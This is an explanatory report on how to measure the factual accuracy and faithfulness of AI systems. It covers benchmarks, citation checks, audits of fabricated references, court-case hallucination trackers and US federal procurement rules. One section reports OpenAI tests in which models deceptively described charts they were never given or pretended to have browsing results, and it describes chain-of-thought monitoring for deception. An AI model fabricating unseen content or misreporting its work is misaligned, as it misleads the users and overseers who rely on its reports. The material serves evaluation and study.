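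Significant accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 per cent, a change small enough that the choice of questions could explain it. Nearly all of the drop came from Gemini and Copilot, since ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The clearest gain was in separating opinion from fact, where the rate of problems fell from 12 to 3 per cent.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it has apparently not published another round. All four assistants have changed since, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to the versions officials use now. The method is still useful, and a ministry could repeat it with its own documents and staff.

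Newer tests of chatbots and news measure different things. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They built queries from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots' results are encouraging for factuality but don't establish faithfulness, because a chatbot can reject a false story and still misquote the article it cites. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a series of reports on chatbots with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

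### Automated tests of summaries and documents

Journalists told the EBU that checking one answer could take several hours. Automated tests take far less time because testers supply the source, so a program only has to compare the answer with that source.

Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools to businesses, runs the best-known test of summaries. It gives a model a passage and instructs it to write a summary using only what the passage contains. A second, smaller model then estimates the probability that the passage supports the summary. If the estimate is too low, the summary counts as hallucinated. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail, so a summary with one unsupported word counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

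Vectara has replaced its original passages with a larger and harder set, because the old one had become too easy for the best models. *The Hallucination Showdown* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had hallucination rates of 10.4 and 10.6 per cent on the new set, a difference too small to matter. For both models, about one summary in ten contained something that the detector could not match to the passage the model had been given.

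Some of those additions are harmless. If a passage mentions Pretoria and the summary adds that Pretoria is in South Africa, a strict detector may flag the addition, though no reader would object to it. Detectors also make mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes Vectara's work on the problem and proposes a different grader, a language model that is given examples of hallucinations marked by people before it judges a new summary.

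A model can also do well on such a test by writing very little. FACTS Grounding, a test from Google DeepMind, prevents this by requiring an answer to respond fully to the user's request and be "fully attributable" to the document. Most of its tasks resemble office work. About 32 per cent require the model to find facts, and 30 per cent require it to find and summarise them. Google DeepMind (2024) initially used three models from different companies as graders, in case a grader favoured answers from its own model family.

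The FACTS suite includes a second version of the test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives results from December 2025 for questions that models answered from supplied documents and questions they had to answer from memory. The results show that a model's ability to do one reveals little about its ability to do the other.

| Model | Supplied document (%) | Memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
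| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

A buyer who looked only at memory scores would choose o3 over Claude 4.5 Opus, but Claude was much better for summarising a consultation response. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but five points lower on sticking to documents, a difference larger than the margins of error. One possible reason is that a model with more knowledge has more to add. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* explains that the test penalises any addition from outside the document, even if it is true.

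These models are now about a year old, so the scores are better evidence about the two abilities than about which product to buy.

### Whether a cited page supports the sentence

When an assistant finds its own sources, a tester has to start from the links. The check works as follows:

1. Save the answer and a copy of every page it links to, because web pages change.
2. List the sentences that make a factual claim, with the links attached to each.
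3. Put "according to this page" in front of the sentence and read the page. If the result is true, the page supports the sentence. Anything else the tester happens to know about the subject is irrelevant.
4. Record whether the page supports the sentence fully, in part or not at all, or contradicts it.

The results give two rates, citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of sentences that their cited pages fully support, and precision is the share of links that support the sentence they accompany. If an answer has ten factual sentences and the cited pages fully support six, its recall is 60 per cent. If it has 12 links and nine support their sentences, its precision is 75 per cent. An answer with ten factual sentences and only one link, which fully supports its sentence, has 100 per cent precision but 10 per cent recall.

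In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people apply these measures to four early AI search engines. On average, the cited pages fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about three-quarters of the links supported the sentences they were attached to. Two years later, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found them all bad at citing news.

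The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that look like research but do not support the claim. Such links can mislead readers who judge an answer by how many sources it lists. In an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, for instance, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

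A tester also has to judge separately whether the cited page is a suitable source, because a page can support a statement that is false. Gemini backed up a statement about Greenland with a link to another conversation with Gemini. The linked text may have supported the statement, but it was no evidence that the statement was true. Perplexity cited a Dutch satirical site in an answer about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, without indicating that the site was satirical.

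Language models can now do much of the reading this testing requires. *HalluHard*, an automated benchmark, checks answers against the full text of their sources, including PDFs, the format of much government and academic writing. The benchmark is still hard for leading models, even with web search. On some tasks, models also hallucinate more in the later turns of a conversation, so an agency should test long drafting sessions as well as single questions.

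### One notice under each method

Suppose that a council publishes this notice:

> The Riverton housing office will close for repairs on Friday 19 June. Tenants may pay rent online or at the library that day. The council does not expect the closure to delay housing applications.

An assistant summarises it, with a link to the notice after each sentence:

> The Riverton housing office will close for repairs on Friday 19 June. Tenants must pay rent online that day. The closure will not delay housing applications. The office normally opens at 9 a.m.

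The first sentence is faithful. The second omits the library and so turns a choice into an obligation. The third states the council's expectation as a fact. The fourth is unfaithful even if it is true, because the notice does not mention opening hours.

| Method | Likely mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist using the EBU criteria | Significant problems with accuracy and context, and lesser ones with opinion and sourcing | A tenant without internet access could miss a payment |
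| Vectara's detector | Hallucinated | The notice does not support the whole summary |
| FACTS Grounding | Fail | The summary is not fully attributable to the notice |
| Citation check | Recall of 25 per cent | The notice fully supports one sentence in four |
| Factuality check | Two true, one false, one unknown until after the closure | Opening hours count as correct |

Suppose someone corrects the second sentence to include the library. The journalist would probably find only minor problems left, because nobody would miss a payment. The detector and FACTS Grounding would still reject the summary over the opening hours and the council's expectation, so a harmful summary and a nearly harmless one would get the same result.

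If the assistant had written only the first sentence, its answer would have passed the detector and scored 100 per cent on the citation check, but the journalist would have objected that tenants need to know how to pay. Methods that check only the sentences in an answer cannot detect omissions, so a test for omissions has to start from the source. An official could list the points that any summary of the notice must include (the date, both ways to pay and the expected effect on applications) and count how many appear in the answer.

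### When the source is missing

Suppose instead that the official asks for a summary but forgets to attach the notice. The only honest reply is to say that the notice is missing, and any summary would be entirely fabricated. This makes the test easy to mark, because markers need no reference answer and don't have to judge whether a paraphrase is faithful.

In 2025, OpenAI tested its models with questions about charts in scientific papers after removing all the images. Its o3 model replied deceptively 87 per cent of the time, in effect describing a chart it had never received. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time. OpenAI also gave both models questions that required web browsing, but disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors. In that test, o3 was deceptive in 61 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 11 per cent.

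OpenAI achieved this by training GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. The training included requests with important content removed and tools that did not work, so the tests closely resembled the training. The model learned to notice missing images much better than it learned to recognise unanswerable questions. On a broader set of such questions, the share on which it correctly abstained rose only from 44 to 53 per cent.

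OpenAI also monitored the written reasoning behind a large sample of conversations representative of real use. It flagged some form of deception in about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 did worse in one category, leaving out citations despite an instruction to include them. In many of those cases, there was no relevant source to cite.

These figures are now out of date. OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-5.4 and added others, including one that checks whether models use a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. According to OpenAI, the later GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. This is good behavior if the model correctly judges which gaps are routine. For example, if a smudge covers the date on a scanned notice, the model should not fill in a plausible date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System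 Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

An agency can easily run the test itself by taking real requests from its staff and damaging the source. It could remove the attachment, substitute a different file, supply a link that returns an error, or cut off a 40-page report after page ten. The shortened report is probably the hardest case for a model, because the first ten pages still contain most of what it needs to sound convincing.

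Testers should also submit the same requests with their files intact, to catch an assistant that claims to have received nothing when it has the file. ChatGPT made this error in practice when it told the German broadcaster ZDF that ZDF had no information on questions about the World Cup, although ZDF did.

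## Counting fabricated references and incidents

Measuring how many fabrications end up in published documents requires checking the documents themselves, because people catch some fabrications before publication and tests of AI systems don't account for this. Researchers have checked millions of scientific papers this way. Others keep lists of court cases and news stories in which a fabrication was discovered, and people often quote the number of entries as if it were a rate.

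### How to audit a reference list

An auditor can check every reference in a document, or a random sample of them, as follows:

1. Take the references from the author's own file if possible, because text copied from a PDF often loses spaces and breaks web addresses.
2. Resolve each identifier. Open the link, DOI or case number, and confirm that it leads to the work named.
3. Search for the title, and compare the authors, journal, year, volume and pages with what the search finds.
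4. If the search finds nothing, look in the issue of the journal that the reference gives, and ask the publisher.
5. Read the relevant part of the source and decide whether it supports the claim.
6. Record the outcome and the evidence for it.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real and supporting | The work exists and backs the claim | A policy states the pension age and cites the law that sets it |
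| Real but not supporting | The work exists but does not back the claim | A lawyer cites a real judgment for a rule that the judges rejected |
| Garbled | The work exists, but the reference gets some details wrong | A brief places *Vela v. City of Houston* in volume 216 of the law reports instead of 276 |
| Nonexistent | There is no such work | The South African draft cites Burman and Sewpersadh's article |
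| Unresolved | The auditor cannot tell whether the work exists | The journal has closed, and no library has the issue |

An auditor who counts every unresolved reference as nonexistent will accuse honest authors of inventing obscure but genuine works.

Software can do much of the work of checking whether references exist. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit organisation, has a free tool that compares legal citations with more than 18 million in its collection. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool does not check whether a case supports the point, which still takes careful reading. AI systems can help with that reading. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It caught all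 the nonexistent cases and 84 per cent of the misrepresented ones, but only 18 per cent of the wrong page numbers, because free databases often leave out official page numbers. It also found more than ten real mistakes, including the one in *Vela*, in briefs that lawyers had filed before AI drafting became common.

The hardest distinction to make is between garbled and nonexistent references. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, audited 50 survey papers about language models and found 13 fabricated references. Nine were "chimeric", meaning they combined plausible details, some from real publications, into a work that does not exist. One of these had the correct identifier for a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title.

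İlter counted the Self-Refine reference as fabricated. Sobel, Liu and Park would ask whether the citation effectively refers to something that exists (*Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). By that test the reference is only garbled, because its identifier leads to the real paper. Another of the nine also had a correct identifier, so this rule would reduce İlter's total from 13 to 11. Either rule is defensible, but an auditor has to choose one before counting.

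### ENISA's footnotes

Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious of two reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published in October and November 2025, because some passages seemed inconclusive and links to sources did not work. Der Spiegel reported that 26 of the 492 footnotes (5.3 per cent) in one of the reports were incorrect, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*.

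"Incorrect" could mean garbled or nonexistent, and heise gives no breakdown. One footnote linked to a supposed Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group. The address contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, which suggests that a program made up the address. Microsoft could still have a page about the group at a different address, in which case the footnote would be a garbled reference to a real source.

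ENISA admitted "deficiencies", blamed human errors and said AI had been allowed to make "minor editorial revisions". If so, the AI tool may have damaged links that worked in an earlier draft. An auditor could check this by comparing the drafts, looking up the dead addresses in a web archive and searching the publishers' sites for the titles. Until someone does, 26 is an upper limit on the number of nonexistent sources among those footnotes.

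The rate does not show that AI was responsible either. Sobel, Liu and Park examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that roughly 6 per cent of citations were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because footnotes to websites go wrong in different ways from citations of cases, but people can clearly reach 5 per cent without AI. The kind of error, together with ENISA's admission that it had used AI, is better evidence against the agency.

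### Audits of scientific papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A program looked for each title in two large catalogues, then searched Google Scholar for those it had not found.

Some genuine references cannot be matched to a catalogue entry because their formatting is odd or no catalogue lists the work. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues treated that share as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. For example, if 0.5 per cent of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.9 per cent had none later, the estimated hallucination rate would be 0.4 per cent.

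By August 2025, an estimated 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv were hallucinated, compared with 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 1.91 per cent on SSRN and 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

Subtracting a baseline removes only errors that stay constant, so the excess could also rise if authors started citing more works that the catalogues do not cover. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that AI is the main cause, since fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44). The method also gives only a rate for a whole archive and cannot identify which references are invented.

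A slightly larger audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* covered about 126 million references and counted individual fabrications instead. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises its results and those of Zhao and colleagues. Two smaller studies looked at computing conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered three leading conferences on language technology, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covered computing education research.

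| Audit | What it covered | What it found | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in four archives, 2020 to 2025 | 0.21 to 1.91% of references by August 2025 | Steepest rise from mid-2024 |
| Topaz and colleagues | About 2.5 million papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers | From 1 paper in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
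| Sakai and colleagues | All papers at three conferences, 2024 and 2025 | Nearly 300 papers with at least one | Half were at the most recent conference |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers up to April 2026 | 30 fabricated references in 14 papers | From 3 to 17 at the one conference with data for both 2025 and 2026 |
| İlter | 9,012 references in 50 survey papers, September 2025 to January 2026 | 13 fabricated references (0.14%) | Not measured |

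All four audits that measured a trend found a rise, but their estimates of the level differ widely. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 per cent means one hallucinated reference for every seven papers. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in only one biomedical paper in 458 that year. Part of the gap probably comes from their methods. Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess, which can include real works that no catalogue lists, while Topaz and colleagues counted references they had positively identified as fabricated, which misses any that look genuine. The true rate in biomedicine is probably somewhere between the two.

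İlter's audit shows that an automated check can badly miscount fabricated references. Its first version, in January 2026, reported that 17 per cent of references could not be traced. After a reader asked about the figures, İlter repeated the audit and withdrew the result. None of the 939 references the original program had called "phantoms" proved to be fabricated. The program had read the references from PDFs and often joined an identifier to the text after it, which made valid identifiers fail. It had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, including three of the four that contained fabrications.

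On its first pass, even the better program marked 49 references as likely fabrications when only five were, and it missed the other eight fabrications because their titles resembled those of real works. The computing education study similarly confirmed only 30 of its 464 candidates. An audit that reports what a program flagged is weak evidence of fabrication unless someone has checked a sample by hand.

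Two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications İlter found. Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that a few bad papers account for most of the problem, but the two findings are compatible. The paper with the most fabrications in İlter's study had seven among 336 references, or 2 per cent, which matches the pattern Zhao and colleagues describe of a few invented sources among many real ones. A reviewer who looked up ten of that paper's references at random would have had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding a fabrication.

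Journals seem to catch few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that about 85 per cent of the hallucinated references were still there.

### The Charlotin database

A list of incidents contains only those that somebody noticed and wrote about, while a scientific audit can find invented references that nobody had noticed. The best-known list is the database of court cases kept by Damien Charlotin, whose software also checked the South African references.

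Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material hallucinated by AI, and if it discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. An allegation by the other side is not enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. The material is usually fake citations, but can also be false quotations or other AI-generated arguments. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

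The database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The earlier totals below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the database itself, and an analysis by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Total cases | Cases added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
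| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. In the United States, which had 1,492 of the cases as of October, Vaquill counted 885 entries for self-represented people (59 per cent) and 587 for lawyers (39 per cent). The US entries for lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

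An entry can record a warning rather than a punishment, and Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 American entries for lawyers. The database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of those 587 entries.

In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which grew from 76 entries in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). People without a lawyer account for 64 per cent of the entries and lawyers for 18 per cent, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group makes and how often judges check them.

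The number of recorded cases also depends on how someone searches. In late July, the legal writer Bryan Garner searched Westlaw, a legal database, for "artificial" near variants of "hallucinate" and found 475 American decisions. Charlotin's list had far more by then, partly because judges can describe an invented case without using either word.

The number of cases per quarter seems to be falling in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools. He also thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

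Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The total rose by 1,644 from mid-December 2025 to late November 2026, but the quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. If the quarterly figures cover every country and are grouped by decision date, about 250 of the additions were decisions from 2025 or earlier that he had missed. Recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. It is also uncertain whether better models explain the fall among people who use free tools. Liu and colleagues gave the same drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and found that the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily. It rose again to 6.6 per cent with GPT-5.1, though that model is now about a year old.

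### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses news reports to track all kinds of harm from AI. It separates incidents, in which an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Each entry has a summary, a reason for the label, and categories for the type of harm, the people affected and the industry.

AI writes each entry's summary and the reason for calling the event an incident, and the OECD labels both accordingly. The OECD entry *South African Lawyers Investigated After AI Tool Generates Fake Legal Citations* concerns lawyers who used a tool called Legal Genius in a licensing dispute. The stated reason for calling this an incident is that the fake citations caused "indirect harm to the justice system and legal rights". Two sentences earlier, the same text says the AI system "directly led" to misinformation in court.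 Both statements can be true, since the tool may have directly produced misinformation that indirectly harmed the courts, but the text does not explain how the court was harmed when it discovered the false references itself.

On this reasoning, almost any invented citation that reaches a judge would be an incident. That rule may be sensible, but it makes the number of incidents depend heavily on which stories journalists choose to cover. A newspaper might report the first lawyer in a country to cite a fake case and ignore the fiftieth. The OECD also states that nobody should report the monitor's information as the official view of the OECD, so "the OECD found" is the wrong way to cite an entry.

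### When nobody knows whether AI was involved

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted this and said she had not checked enough. She could not explain where the cases had come from, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court did not determine how the citations originated.

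The research company Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 supposedly documented failures in its LLM Production Incident Tracker, although the tracker's rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved, a claim that the judgment, though real, does not support.

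A lawyer's denial does not prove that AI was not used. In *Prososki v. Regan*, an earlier divorce appeal before the Nebraska Supreme Court, numerous citations and quotations were nonexistent or inaccurate. VinciWorks' *When AI lies* reports that the lawyer said he had not used AI when a judge asked him, then admitted days later that he had.

The accurate entry for *State v. Smith* would therefore be "unknown". A tracker could add a separate field that records whether the court found AI use, the author admitted it, someone alleged it, or the author denied it. Readers could then count only the confirmed cases, or add the suspected ones and see how much the total changes. Lee includes disputed cases in the list but tells readers to distinguish a judge's findings from admissions and allegations.

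Sobel, Liu and Park argue that courts should treat citation errors the same way whatever their source. But the source matters when the counts are used to judge AI systems, because if people invented some of the cases, attributing all of them to AI overstates how much the systems fabricated.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents on a list is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = filings × share with an invention × share of those that get onto the list

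Suppose that the courts of one country have these figures in two successive years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of these that get onto the list | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |

The list doubles although the rate per filing has fallen by a fifth. The actual number of affected filings has not changed, so the whole increase comes from better detection. The list can also shrink while the rate rises. If judges grew tired of the subject in a third year and the share of affected filings that reached the list fell back to 10 per cent, a rise in the rate to 0.12 per cent would give 1,500 affected filings but only 150 recorded incidents. The fall in Charlotin's quarterly figures could therefore mean that lawyers are filing fewer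 fabrications, or that judges are writing about fewer of them.

eDiscovery Today rejects the idea that better detection explains the growth up to 2025. If it did, the argument goes, people would also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But a case needs a judge who noticed the problem and wrote about it at the time. Hardly anyone goes back through old filings to look for fake citations, so an invention that everyone missed in 2023 is likely to stay off the list however good detection becomes. Detection probably does not explain the whole increase, but this argument cannot rule out a large effect.

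The study by Sobel, Liu and Park supplies the missing denominator, and it found no spike in invalid citations up to 2025. This is compatible with Charlotin's growing list, because ordinary mistakes could easily hide thousands of invented cases. Suppose a million filings contain ten citations each, and 6 per cent of those citations are invalid. If 2,000 of the filings each had three sound citations replaced with invented ones, the invalid share would rise only from 6.00 to 6.06 per cent. The finding is good evidence that invented citations had not overwhelmed the courts by 2025, but it doesn't show that they were rare enough to ignore, since one invented case can mislead a judge in a way that a wrong volume number seldom does.

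Incident lists are still useful for questions that do not need a rate. More than 2,000 decisions are ample evidence that the problem recurs in many courts, and they show how judges respond to it. They also give a minimum number of cases, provided someone has checked whether AI was involved in each.

To measure how often its own publications cite nonexistent sources, a government would have to audit a random sample of them. Suppose a ministry randomly picks 60 of the documents it published last year and checks every reference. If it finds no nonexistent sources, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent confidence upper limit of about 5 per cent on the share of its documents that contain one. Repeating the audit each year with the same method would show a trend that does not depend on whether journalists were looking.

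## Official accuracy rules and what tests can show

A ministry that knows how often its AI system is wrong still has to decide whether that error rate is acceptable. Several governments now have rules on the accuracy of AI systems, but most of these rules use words such as "truthful" or "appropriate" and give no figure. Testers therefore have to work out which measurement, if any, would show compliance.

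The most direct rule is the US Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets federal purchasing policy, gives agencies their instructions in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must be "truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis, and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

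### What M-26-04 requires

An agency that wants to buy a language model must request four things from the vendor:

- a policy on acceptable and unacceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's summary of matters such as training, known risks and test results
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox.

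None of these has to contain an accuracy figure, though OMB notes that the cards often include benchmark scores. If the planned use calls for it, an agency may also ask what the developer did in training to make outputs factual, how the model's standing instructions deal with incomplete information, how the model scored for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and what features make it cite its sources. But OMB sets no minimum score, so a vendor could supply every document on the list for a model that is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and the agency would have to decide for itself whether the model was truthful.

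The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that the memorandum does not forbid any particular model. But OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The firm also warns that vendors could be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money.

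Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must include a process for staff to report violations. These reports show how a model fails in an agency's own work, which public benchmarks cannot show, but like lists of incidents, they do not give an error rate. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so agencies have little time to find out whether their models are improving under the policy.

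M-26-04 does not cover national security systems or AI that a contractor uses "incidentally" for administrative purposes. OMB's example of incidental use is AI that the contractor chose to use when the work did not require it. A case like Deloitte's Australian review is hard to classify, because writing a report a client has paid for is hardly administrative, but a consultant who drafts it with a chatbot has usually chosen to use one. An agency that wants the rule to apply should say so in the contract.

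The memorandum also governs only the models that agencies acquire and does not require anyone to check the documents they publish. Its first footnote misnumbers Executive Order 14319 as 14139, an error that no test of a vendor's model would have caught. The American health department's notices citing five untraceable articles came out in June 2026, three months after the deadline for the new policies.

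### Turning the principle into a test

Read literally, "truthful" allows no false answers. No test can show that a model meets this standard, because a run of correct answers only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Every current model would also fail it, since even the leader on AA-Omniscience gets about one question in eight wrong. An agency therefore has to read "truthful" as requiring a sufficiently low error rate on the agency's own questions, and has to choose that rate.

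The duty to acknowledge uncertainty applies only when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This depends on the available evidence, not on whether the model can answer correctly. For example, the contents of volume 41 of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* are complete and anyone can look them up. A model that invents an article in that volume is not truthful, but on a strict reading it has not breached this duty. Most abstention tests measure whether a model declines to answer questions it cannot answer correctly, so they only partly match the wording of the duty.

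A test closer to the official accuracy rules would use three sets of 200 questions. The first set would have settled answers. The second would have questions that no reliable source answers, such as how many households a grant will reach when nobody has estimated the number. The third would have questions on which reliable sources disagree, such as the death toll of a war. The model should answer the first set, decline to answer the second, and report the disagreement in the third.

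Suppose it does this for 180, 150 and 90 questions respectively. Its overall score is 70 per cent, but it fails to mention the disagreement on more than half of the disputed questions. An agency should therefore look at each result separately.

### How agencies have applied the memorandum

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff dated 8 May, goes further than OMB. The letter tells staff to include minimum accuracy thresholds in their invitations to vendors, and requires testing before a system goes into use. It gives no number, so staff must choose one for each purchase, which is reasonable because a tool for sorting emails needs less accuracy than one for summarising safety reports. But the letter does not explain how to choose a threshold or which error rate to apply it to.

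The department's standard contract clause is easier to satisfy. It defines truth-seeking as being "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs". The contractor promises that it has used reasonably designed processes, including safeguards against "hallucinated or fabricated content". It could keep that promise even if its model often fabricated facts. Evaluators can test a safeguard by asking the model the same questions with it switched on and off. If the share of invented references falls from 6 to 2 per cent, the safeguard works, but the department still has to decide whether 2 per cent is acceptable.

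Contractors must also check every year that their systems still comply, and give the department a summary if it asks. If the department finds a serious failure, it can set a deadline for correcting it, then withhold payment, suspend some functions or end the contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, published two drafts of its own clause before settling on a final version. The wording of the main duty changed each time:

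| Version | Main duty on accuracy | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system is truthful | Evidence about the contractor's conduct |
| June 2026 draft | Ensure that the developer builds and monitors the model in line with the principles | Evidence about how the developer built and monitored the model |
| Final clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026 | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy | Evidence about the contractor's conduct |

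The first draft was GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the second, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports the final text. An error rate cannot settle whether a contractor made reasonable efforts, because the rate can also depend on how unusual the subject is and, if the contractor resells a model, on how well another company built it.

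Another duty in the final clause is easier to measure. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes a model's outputs less truthful. To detect such a change, it has to run the same test before and after each update. It would need roughly 3,800 questions for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2 to 3 per cent, or fewer if it put the same questions to both versions.

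The final clause gives little protection against fabrications in consultants' reports. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause does not apply if the contractor uses a language model only on its internal systems. The March draft would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used to perform the contract, normally within 30 days of winning it.

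The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates for choosing which documents to request, instructing vendors and writing contracts, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Compliance with the White House rules is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of a purchase.

### Vendors that assess themselves

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objects mainly that M-26-04 lets agencies rely on vendors' own scores, even though vendors gain from good results and can tune their models to popular benchmarks. An earlier OMB memorandum required independent evaluation, which M-26-04 does not mention. Hickok also objects that agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent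 practicable", although most leading developers already had contracts.

These are serious weaknesses. Hickok also complains that users' reports go to the vendor and not the government, but this is only partly right. M-26-04 requires agencies to have their own reporting process, but it doesn't specify who should receive the reports, and nobody has to publish them.

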